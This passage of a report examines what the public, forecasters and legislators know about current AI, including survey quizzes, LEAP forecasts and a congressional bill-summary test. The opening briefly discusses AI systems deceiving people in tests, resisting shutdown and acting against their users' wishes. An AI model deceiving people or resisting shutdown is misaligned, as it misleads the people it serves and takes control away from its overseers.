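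The item on genuine emotions differs in that no accepted test could settle whether current systems feel anything, though most AI researchers doubt that they do. A new model couldn't refute a belief about this, just as it couldn't refute the belief that AI can't be creative.

Even answers to the deception and shutdown items depend on what people take "can" to mean. A system that has deceived someone in a test can deceive, even if it seldom does so in ordinary use. A respondent who said that AI can't deceive people may have been describing how ChatGPT usually behaves.

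People also have different systems in mind when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Someone picturing the Terminator will probably answer the shutdown question correctly, but for the wrong reason.

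Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the survey results as "a clear mandate for policymakers" and highlights that people with higher quiz scores wanted tighter safeguards. The sponsor's aims are less likely to bias the quiz than the opinion questions, because most quiz items have right answers, but they could still affect which items were chosen. The quiz covered deception and resistance to shutdown, which are central to the institute's case for regulation. A quiz about tax returns and programming would have produced different scores and perhaps different groups.

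### Can people pass by doubting everything?

In late 2024, the Rutgers researchers also tested what Americans know about AI in general. They asked respondents whether each of eight statements was accurate or inaccurate, with "not sure" as a third option. They put 27% of respondents in the low-knowledge group, 51% in the medium group and 23% in the high group, which required at least five correct answers.

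Only three of the eight statements were true, so someone who called all eight inaccurate would have got five right and been placed in the high-knowledge group. Someone who believed all eight would have got three right and been placed in the medium group. The test therefore rewards blanket scepticism, which is a problem if the aim is to find out whether people doubt AI too much.

By the summer of 2026 the quiz had 12 statements, and people got 48% of them right on average. Daily AI users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. The share of all adults who said this had risen from 50% in late 2024 to 59%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

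The 48% is hard to interpret. Guessing would give 50%, but if people could again answer "not sure", some of the points they missed reflect uncertainty rather than false beliefs. The researchers also drew the 2026 sample from an online panel that people choose to join, then reweighted the sample to match the population.

### The chatbot as a database

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses survey data that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research collected from 2,301 US adults in August 2025. 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what a chatbot does when it gets a question, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes the reply. Only 28% chose the answer that Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses which words should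 come next based on patterns it has learned.

Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. Frequent users were more likely to know that models learn from huge amounts of text, so people seem to learn something from using AI. But only 51% of the public knew that "hallucination" means that AI makes things up, and users did about as well on this as non-users (49% and 52%).

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. That seems right, but the same belief can also make people expect too little, because a machine that only retrieves stored answers could never prove a new theorem or debug a program that nobody had seen before. A person with this belief can be too trusting about a date in history and also too dismissive about original research. Two-thirds of Americans chose either the database or the script, and both answers suggest that a chatbot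 can only give back what somebody has already put in.

This answer key is also becoming outdated, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched one list its sources has some reason to say that it looks things up, though the model still composes the answer itself and can get it wrong.

### How reliable people think AI is

How many people say they trust AI's answers depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In a 2024 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, only 8% of Americans thought that chatbots' results were always or often factual (Fortune, 2024). But 47% told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. Pew Research Center found that 53% of people who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them.

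These figures don't show that trust rose sixfold in two years. "Always or often" is a much higher standard than "some trust", and the NORC poll came out during an election campaign, when many people were worried about fake videos and misinformation.

It is also unclear which of these people were wrong. The best models of 2026 seldom gave a wrong answer on a single try in Google's test of easy questions, so it is reasonable to trust a current chatbot a fair amount on everyday facts. Believing that its answers never need checking is clearly an overestimate, but few people seem to go that far. Only 10% of YouGov's respondents trusted AI a great deal to be accurate, and 6% of those Pew asked trusted search summaries a lot.

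The Wisconsin survey found that 48.8% of respondents thought generative AI produces reliable content, but only 25.6% thought it can tell what is true from what is false. These beliefs are consistent if people picture AI as a database, like a telephone directory, which can be reliable without being able to detect false information.

People were more doubtful about AI's judgement and originality. In YouGov's poll, which ended on 2 April 2026, 23% trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 32% to make unbiased ones and 38% to create original ideas, while 52% had little or no trust in its originality. That distrust was easier to defend in April than at the end of the year, after AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof. But "original" is vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of creative work such as poems.

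### Crediting AI with feelings

Some people believe that AI systems already have feelings. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has asked about this since 2021 in its survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives the results from late 2024, when 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults said sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said they don't and 38% weren't sure.

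The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform many academics use to recruit participants. Only 11% thought sentient AI exists, and 64% said it doesn't. The Prolific group knew AI better, as 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample.

Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to AI didn't help explain why the Prolific group credited AI with less of a mind. In their analysis, people who read or watched more about AI tended to credit it with slightly more of a mind. Something the survey didn't measure must account for most of the difference, so the result doesn't show that using AI makes people less likely to believe it feels things.

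The form of the question matters here too. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked for the probability, rather than a yes or no, that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from their own point of view. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, so a minority in each group must have given high probabilities. The two groups' answers were closer than the common picture of a naive public would suggest.

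The same study asked whether AI would *need* subjective experience to do various tasks as well as a human. Most of the public thought it would need this to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among the researchers, no task got a majority. These answers don't measure beliefs about what AI can do today, because someone can think a good therapist needs feelings without having any view on how well current chatbots do the job.

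Still, the answers suggest one way people could arrive at outdated beliefs. A person who thinks that judging requires feelings, and that AI has none, will infer that AI can't judge as well as a human. They may then see no reason to check how it performs.

AIMS is unusual in having asked the same questions several times. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that people's tendency to credit AI with a mind was surprisingly high in 2021 and rose significantly by 2023. This doesn't necessarily mean people became more mistaken, since a mind includes the ability to reason as well as to feel, and AI got much better at reasoning tasks in those two years. The researchers also urge caution about the trend up to 2024.

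### The direction and size of the error

By their own account, more Americans have underestimated AI's progress than overestimated it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said slower. This measures surprise rather than knowledge, since headlines can surprise people who don't know what current systems do. But it fits the quiz results, in which the two most common mistakes were believing AI can't do something it can.

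Whether people seem to overrate or underrate AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask. A quiz mostly about things AI can do will mainly catch people who underrate it, and the reverse is true of a quiz mostly about things it can't do. Nobody could draw a random sample of everything AI might do, so a total score can't show whether the public expects too much or too little overall. There is evidence, though, that many Americans don't realise AI can act against the wishes of the people using it, that a sizeable minority think it may have feelings, and that few trust it completely. There is much less evidence for other countries.

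Measuring how long people stay wrong is harder still. Take everyone who held a belief on the day it became false, and let S(t) be the share of them who still hold it t months later. The average lag is the area under that curve:

average lag = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt.

A single poll gives at most one point on the curve. Suppose it found that half of these people still held the belief after 12 months. If they were dropping it at a steady proportional rate, the average lag would be about 17 months (12/ln 2). But the average could be as low as six months, if half changed their minds at once and the other half did so just after the poll, and it has no upper limit, because some might never change their minds.

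Two more polls would narrow this down if they asked the same question about a task that AI became able to do at a known date. A good question would be "Can AI complete a programming job that takes a skilled person an hour?", since the answer changed in about March 2025. Asking about deception would work poorly because there is no agreed date when AI first became able to deceive.

Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion about AI. The questions that pollsters repeat are mostly about sentiment, such as Ipsos's yearly question about nervousness. Rutgers has surveyed Americans three times since 2024 and found that the share who say they understand AI rose by nine points. The surveys can't show whether people's understanding improved, because Rutgers expanded its quiz from eight statements to 12.

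## Who forecasts AI progress better, the public or experts?

A forecast about AI eventually turns out right or wrong, unlike most poll answers. Researchers have also asked experts and the public the same forecasting questions, which makes the two groups easier to compare. If the public generally lagged behind experts, we would expect it to predict slower progress. It mostly does in recent surveys, but in 2018 it predicted much faster progress than experts did.

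### The 2018 survey

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults how likely it was that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by certain years. The median estimate was 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a report from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. When Zhang and Dafoe combined all the answers into a single curve, the probability reached 50% in 2026.

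*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2061, 35 years later than the public's.

Part of this gap could come from the wording, because the researchers' question set a stricter standard, requiring machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that this might have made some difference, but that the gap was still quite large. She added that a pilot survey of the public had used the researchers' definition. But the definition GovAI prints for the pilot is much easier to satisfy, describing systems that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". Respondents to the pilot gave a median chance of 44% within ten years, lower than in the main survey even though the standard was no harder.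 People may have been reporting a general sense of how soon powerful AI would come, without paying much attention to the definition.

A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh is better evidence because he surveyed both experts and non-experts. The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, while the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. But the non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most people.

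AI researchers have since moved towards the public's view. In a 2022 round of their survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. In 2023 they gave 2047. But in the same 2023 survey, the date they gave for even odds that AI could fully automate every occupation was 2116. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. The two dates therefore can't both be right, and experts' long-range forecasts evidently depend on wording too.

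As of December 2026, no AI system meets Zhang and Dafoe's definition, which makes no exception for physical work such as plumbing. This doesn't refute the public's forecast, because a 50% chance that something will happen leaves a 50% chance that it won't. It doesn't vindicate the researchers either, because their date is decades away. The researchers also predicted that AI would outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, which was, if anything, too late. The 2018 results do show that the public hasn't always expected less of AI than experts do.

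### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the results of its first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters (people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the US public.

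Each month panellists answer five or six questions, each with background information, usually the latest figure for whatever they are forecasting, and rules for how the answer will be decided. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they typically give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. The institute pays everyone for taking part and awards prizes for accuracy, scored so that people do best by reporting what they really believe. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median member of the public spent 29.

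Many of LEAP's public panellists have more practice at forecasting than most people, because they had already taken part in the institute's research projects, some of which lasted several weeks. The institute weights their answers to match the US population on age, education, party and other characteristics, but this doesn't correct for their practice at forecasting.

LEAP's background material also corrects some of the panellists' outdated beliefs about current AI before they make their forecasts. A panellist who didn't know in mid-2025 that the best model solved 19% of FrontierMath's problems learned it from the question. Someone who predicts slow progress after seeing the latest score therefore isn't necessarily out of date. People who never see such figures could be further from the experts than LEAP's public panellists are.

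### A small gap that grows with time

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts where it was clear which answer implied more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 48 forecasts (71%) and more in 14 (21%), and the two groups did not differ significantly in the other six (9%). The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, many of which asked about several dates or percentiles, so they are not independent tests.

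The count shows how often the groups differed, but not by how much. For that, Murphy and colleagues use a statistic called Cliff's delta. If E is the forecast of a randomly chosen expert and U that of a randomly chosen member of the public, then

δ = P(E > U) − P(E < U).

The measure of difference between the two groups is zero if neither tends to give higher forecasts, and one if every expert gives a higher forecast than every member of the public. Across the 68 forecasts, it averaged 0.16 in the direction of experts expecting faster progress. Leaving ties aside, if we paired a random expert with a random member of the public, the expert would expect faster progress in about 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. Expertise is therefore a weak guide to whether someone expects faster progress than a given member of the public.

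On several questions, the medians were much further apart for later dates than for earlier ones.

| Forecast | Date | Public median | Expert median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, Tiers 1–3 | End of 2025 | 27% | 31% |
| Best FrontierMath score, Tiers 1–3 | End of 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | 2027 | 5% | 7% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | 2030 | 12% | 20% |
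| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs | 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs | 2040 | 15% | 25% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 10% | 18% |

The public expected more than experts did from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 but less in 2040. The two groups' forecasts for FrontierMath differed by four percentage points for the end of 2025 and by 25 points for the end of 2030. So the public expected AI to keep improving, but expected progress to slow down sooner than the experts did. This would fit the tendency to underestimate compound growth, though people can also have good reasons to expect progress to slow down. Some experts expected a slowdown too, including one who wrote that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was already over.

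Expert and public forecasts overlapped even on FrontierMath. For 2030, the middle half of experts gave central forecasts of 60% to 90%, while the middle half of the public gave 35% to 70%.

### The disputed scenario question

In LEAP's first wave, the institute also asked about AI progress as a whole, describing "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. On average, the public gave this scenario 26% and experts gave it 23%. As in 2018, the public seemed to expect more than experts did when asked about powerful AI in general.

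Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as the chance of each scenario. But panellists had been forecasting the share of LEAP's panel that in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the critic titotal explained why the two differ.

One panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 20% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both expect an average of 20% of the panel to choose "rapid", so both could answer 20%, but only the second sees any chance that a majority will choose it. An average answer of 23% is compatible with either view. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted this point and corrected both the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement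 of the panel.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The question had no slower option, so someone who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level would have had to treat "slow" as the best match. The forecasts for that scenario therefore combine expectations of slow progress with expectations of no progress.

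The 26% and 23% are therefore poor evidence that the public thought rapid progress more likely than experts did. The overall comparison is much more reliable, because the scenario question is only one of the 14 questions it uses.

### The spring 2026 wave

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

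They also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The groups nearly agreed on this question, with median forecasts of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters.

These two sets of answers are hard to reconcile unless progress slows sharply after 2026. To rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. The experts' other median implies that it would then take until the middle of 2030 to reach eight hours, doubling only about every 34 months. By the same calculation, the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to 15 under the superforecasters' answers, and from about eight months to more than seven years under the public's.

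The public's forecast required progress to become roughly 12 times slower than even METR's slowest published estimate, a doubling time of about seven months. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the possibility that the longest tasks are harder in ways their length doesn't capture. The forecast is also based on two medians, which may not match any one person's view.

In the same wave, the institute repeated a question from LEAP's first survey, about nine months earlier, on how much impact AI will have had on society by 2040. Respondents answered using a ten-level "technological Richter scale" devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who took part in both waves, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters,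 and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

LEAP asked the same people the same question twice, so it comes closer than most surveys to showing how quickly each group changes its mind. The superforecasters' average forecast moved more than five times as far as the public's. Superforecasters have the best forecasting record of the three groups, so their shift is some reason to think that the new evidence justified a change. But individuals disagreed a lot. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

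Nobody will score this question, because the institute considers it too subjective. It also concerns AI's impact, which depends on regulation, cost and what people want as well as capability. Someone might follow every new model and still see no reason to raise their estimate of AI's impact from the level of credit cards to that of electricity.

### How the forecasts have turned out

METR updated its results on 8 May 2026, while the eighth wave was still open. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, this already exceeded the public's median year-end forecast, and the experts' forecast was only about 10% higher.

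AI has probably exceeded the experts' forecast too. METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of very roughly seven hours, about twice that forecast and close to the eight hours that the median expert expected for 2030. But METR's new tasks differ from those on which the panellists based their forecasts.

The best FrontierMath score on Tiers 1–3 had reached 29% by August 2025 and had not changed when Murphy and colleagues published their paper in November. This was just above the public's median forecast for the end of that year and just below the experts'. The forecasts for 2030, 50% from the public and 75% from the experts, look much too low. GPT-6 Astra saturated the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so it would very probably beat both forecasts on Tiers 1–3 four years early. However, the forecasting question excludes Tier 4, so a Tier 4 score can't settle it. If Epoch AI also revises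 the lower tiers, the institute's rules require a test on the original problems.

The Millennium Prize question shows how wording can make a forecast about something other than the event people care about. In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public and the superforecasters gave largely similar answers, so neither the public nor the experts can claim to have foreseen OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which came about a year after the survey.

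Some of the experts who gave low chances thought the task was beyond current AI. One mathematician wrote that existing models did not seem capable of this kind of creative mathematics. Others cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Those who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one and would do so within a year or a year and a half. A rival company solved one about 20 months after he spoke.

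Other low forecasts had more to do with the question's rules than with AI. The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. He therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

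Mayland will probably get an excellent score for that 2%, although AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before the deadline. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the Clay Institute recognises a solution by the end of 2030, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 and Mayland's 40% scores 0.36, while simply saying 50% would have scored 0.25. If recognition comes later, the 20% forecast scores 0.04 and Mayland's scores 0.16. A delay would make the more sceptical forecast look better, and it could well happen, since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved.

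Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In LEAP's fourth wave, which closed on 20 December 2025, their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

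That result comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so a 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The earlier models had each solved at most one problem, but together they had solved three. The question also concerns the best score by any model, so one lucky run is enough to settle it. The experts' forecast was too low under the rules of the question, but GPT-5.2's score alone doesn't show that they misjudged AI's programming ability by five years.

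An earlier study makes bad luck a less likely explanation. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and about 80 superforecasters made forecasts about AI and other risks. In a follow-up published in September 2025, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Murphy and colleagues note that the small group of AI experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters. The study did not include the public, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

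### Does the faster forecaster know more?

Experts have forecast AI progress slightly better than the public so far, but the evidence comes from only a handful of questions. LEAP has forecasts from both groups on 80% horizons and FrontierMath, and the public's median forecasts were lower on both and look less accurate. The two groups were about equally far off on the Millennium question.

When AI progress exceeds nearly everyone's forecast, the highest forecast comes closest, whatever the reasoning behind it. The LEAP data give a reason not to treat that closeness as a sign of skill. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some of their public panellists, and the less accurate forecasters tended to predict faster progress on the Millennium question and on driverless trips. The correlations were weak, and on other questions, such as AI investment, they ran in the opposite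 direction.

Forecasts of rapid progress have also been wrong. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, the best models were still worse than Epoch AI's staff at the staff's own work. Most LEAP experts had been much more cautious than the heads of AI companies, and their caution was justified on this point.

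People's views on when powerful AI will arrive may not help them predict the next year's results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of forecasts for 2025. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think powerful AI is far off, because they doubt the benchmarks measure what matters.

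Most of LEAP's questions will take years to resolve, including one from the ninth wave on when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The institute plans to compare the accuracy of experts and the public as the answers come in. Until then, the evidence that both groups have underestimated the pace of AI progress is stronger than the evidence that either group forecasts it better.

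## What do legislators and officials know about current AI, and how do they learn it?

Pollsters have asked legislators and officials how informed they feel about AI and what they want done about it. The answers don't show whether their beliefs about what AI can do are up to date.

The best-documented survey covers elected officials in US counties, cities and townships. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. About half (52%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

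OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, and the share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Officials had clearly noticed a change. But the researchers asked about AI's effects on things like jobs and surveillance between 2025 and 2050, so we can't tell which tasks the officials thought AI could do in 2023. The results are also more than three years old.

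YouGov surveyed 108 UK members of Parliament in May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, though with so small a sample the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 16% to 30%. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* adds that only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. These figures describe the previous House of Commons, and about half of today's MPs first entered Parliament at the 2024 election.

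For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy Teneo, pollsters asked 102 UK MPs in early 2026 which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first with 31%, followed by unpredictable harms with 29%. The argument about unpredictable harms starts from the claim that AI is developing much faster than the rules meant to control it. Many MPs therefore expect their colleagues to take rapid progress seriously, but an MP can believe that AI is advancing quickly without knowing what it can do now.

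Teneo also surveyed 502 UK technology workers, and Hale reports in *The next few months and years will be pivotal* that many of them doubted politicians' understanding of AI. They may be right, but they aren't good judges of MPs. Only 21% correctly picked fraud and abuse as the argument MPs find most persuasive, when guessing among the six options would have given 17%.

Recent polls of congressional aides mostly cover the politics of AI rather than what aides believe it can do. HillFaith's *Hill Staff Views* reports that 57% of aides in one survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of senior aides thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework.

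### Feeling informed and being right

Some officials now learn about policy from AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) describes the consultancy Penta Group's survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. AI informed the views of 27% of them, up from 17% in 2025 and now level with experts and web searches.

A chatbot is an especially risky source about AI because, unless it searches the web, it describes AI as it was when its training data ended.

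The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama said he talks to ChatGPT on long drives and asks it about Medicare and Medicaid. He compared this to talking to an expert but said he can't tell whether the answers are completely correct. If he was using the voice mode that Willison described, he was talking to a weak model whose knowledge was about two years old. A senator who uses AI this way could feel well informed about it, with some justification, and still be two years behind.

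Conversely, an official who admits to feeling uninformed may simply have noticed how quickly AI changes. Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge in the Rutgers surveys, so the 52% of local officials do not necessarily know less about AI than the 30%.

Some legislators do keep up with current AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Dave Min's office, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April 2026. Many members raised concerns about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently announced and was offering only to selected customers because it could apparently break into the computer systems of banks and government agencies. Hardly any voters could have tried it. The members knew about Mythos because Anthropic had announced it, and they could not have asked about a model that a company had kept secret.

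### Who explains AI to Congress

Legislators can make good decisions about a technology they don't understand if they have trustworthy advisers who do. Congress has fewer such advisers than it used to. *Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*, submitted to a House subcommittee, reports that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. Since the mid-1970s, in-house expertise has shrunk by 45% at Congress's main support agencies, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Budget Office.

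The Brennan Center cites a 2016 survey, conducted well before ChatGPT's release, in which 81% of senior congressional staffers said access to nonpartisan policy expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with the access they had.

Congress also used to have its own agency for advice on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee heads, under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team to take over some of this work, and the team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls it "better than nothing".

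The closed office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Transformer puts the combined 2025 lobbying spending of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at $48.5 million. Much of Meta's and Google's spending had nothing to do with AI, but the comparison suggests how little independent advice would cost. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

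Without such an office, legislators rely more on the companies. Samuel Hammond, also of the foundation, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Companies provide some of the missing guidance through briefings, and they also supply witnesses for hearings. The heads of OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft testified at a Senate hearing in May 2025. The witnesses at a House hearing included two company founders, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a think-tank fellow. Two hearings can't show how much Congress depends on companies overall.

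Company witnesses are hard to replace because they know things that nobody else does. An independent academic may not know that an unreleased model exists. But a company may exaggerate what its models can do when it wants investment or government contracts, and understate it when it wants to avoid regulation. Legislators who hear only from companies can't easily tell whether a claim is exaggerated or understated.

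### The bill-summary test

On 25 June 2026 Karen Donfried, the director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a House committee that her agency had tried using AI to summarise bills and that less than 3% of the results met its standards. Lawmakers were "stunned", according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Representative Julie Johnson said policymakers "can't have a false sense of security of the accuracy of AI". *Mix and Match*, from First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, describes others nodding along as though the result confirmed their doubts.

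Twelve analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) write the bill summaries on Congress's official website. They can't keep up, so thousands of bills have a late summary or none. To see whether AI could help, CRS gave about 1,000 bills to six products built on language models. Its employees reviewed 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and found about 90 fit to publish.

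Accounts differ on when CRS tested the six models. FedScoop reports that the testing took place "over two years". First Branch Forecast reports instead that the models were released over two years, and that Donfried's written testimony places the testing in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024).

Statements from the time support the earlier date. In January 2024 Conklin (2024), the Library of Congress's chief information officer, described an initial experiment on bill summaries already under way. In March, FedScoop reported, the interim director of CRS spoke of developing five models for the job. In April Newlen (2024) told Congress in a statement that the agency was evaluating generative AI alongside older methods. If the testing did end in September 2024, even the newest product was nearly 21 months old by the hearing.

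First Branch Forecast reports that CRS used the free versions of popular products, but neither it nor FedScoop names the six. Free versions could be well behind the best models available at the time. ChatGPT, which may have been among the six, ran its free version on GPT-3.5, the model it had launched with in 2022, until May 2024.

CRS reported that 3% of the AI summaries met all its standards together, so the share that were accurate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. If there were four standards and a summary's chance of meeting each was independent of the others, a 42% chance of meeting each one would give about a 3% chance of meeting all four (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03). Alternatively, nearly all the summaries might have been accurate but failed on relevance.

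The figure also combines six products. If each produced 500 of the 3,000 summaries, the best one could have passed up to 18% of the time, with the other five never passing. That would still be a poor rate, but CRS would only need to use the best product.

The figure also doesn't measure how useful the summaries were as drafts. An analyst might fix one rejected summary in five minutes and have to rewrite another from scratch. We would also want to know how often a human analyst's first draft passes the same review. The task is harder than it sounds, because a CRS summary has to explain how a bill would change existing law, and a chatbot given only the bill would often have had to guess what that law was.

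The test shows, on a large sample, that free chatbots of that period could not write summaries that CRS would publish unedited. It is weak evidence about the systems of June 2026, and weaker still about those of December. Between the end of the test and the hearing, the length of software task that AI can complete grew more than tenfold. Nobody can convert that growth into a pass rate for bill summaries, and current models might still fail often. But members who took the 3% as a fact about AI in 2026 were relying on a test of products from 2024 or earlier.

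Other trials have gone better, though none is a fair comparison. The Baroni Center's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2025) describes a pilot in which two researchers used ChatGPT and Grok to analyse a defence reform bill. A panel that included Senate committee staff examined the results, and the researchers concluded that AI speeds up legislative research. But they studied only one reform package and didn't have to meet CRS's publication standards. In *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Steil mentioned that House member Keith Self's staff had built their own AI tool to summarise new bills. An office can use a rough summary internally more easily than CRS can publish one on an official website.

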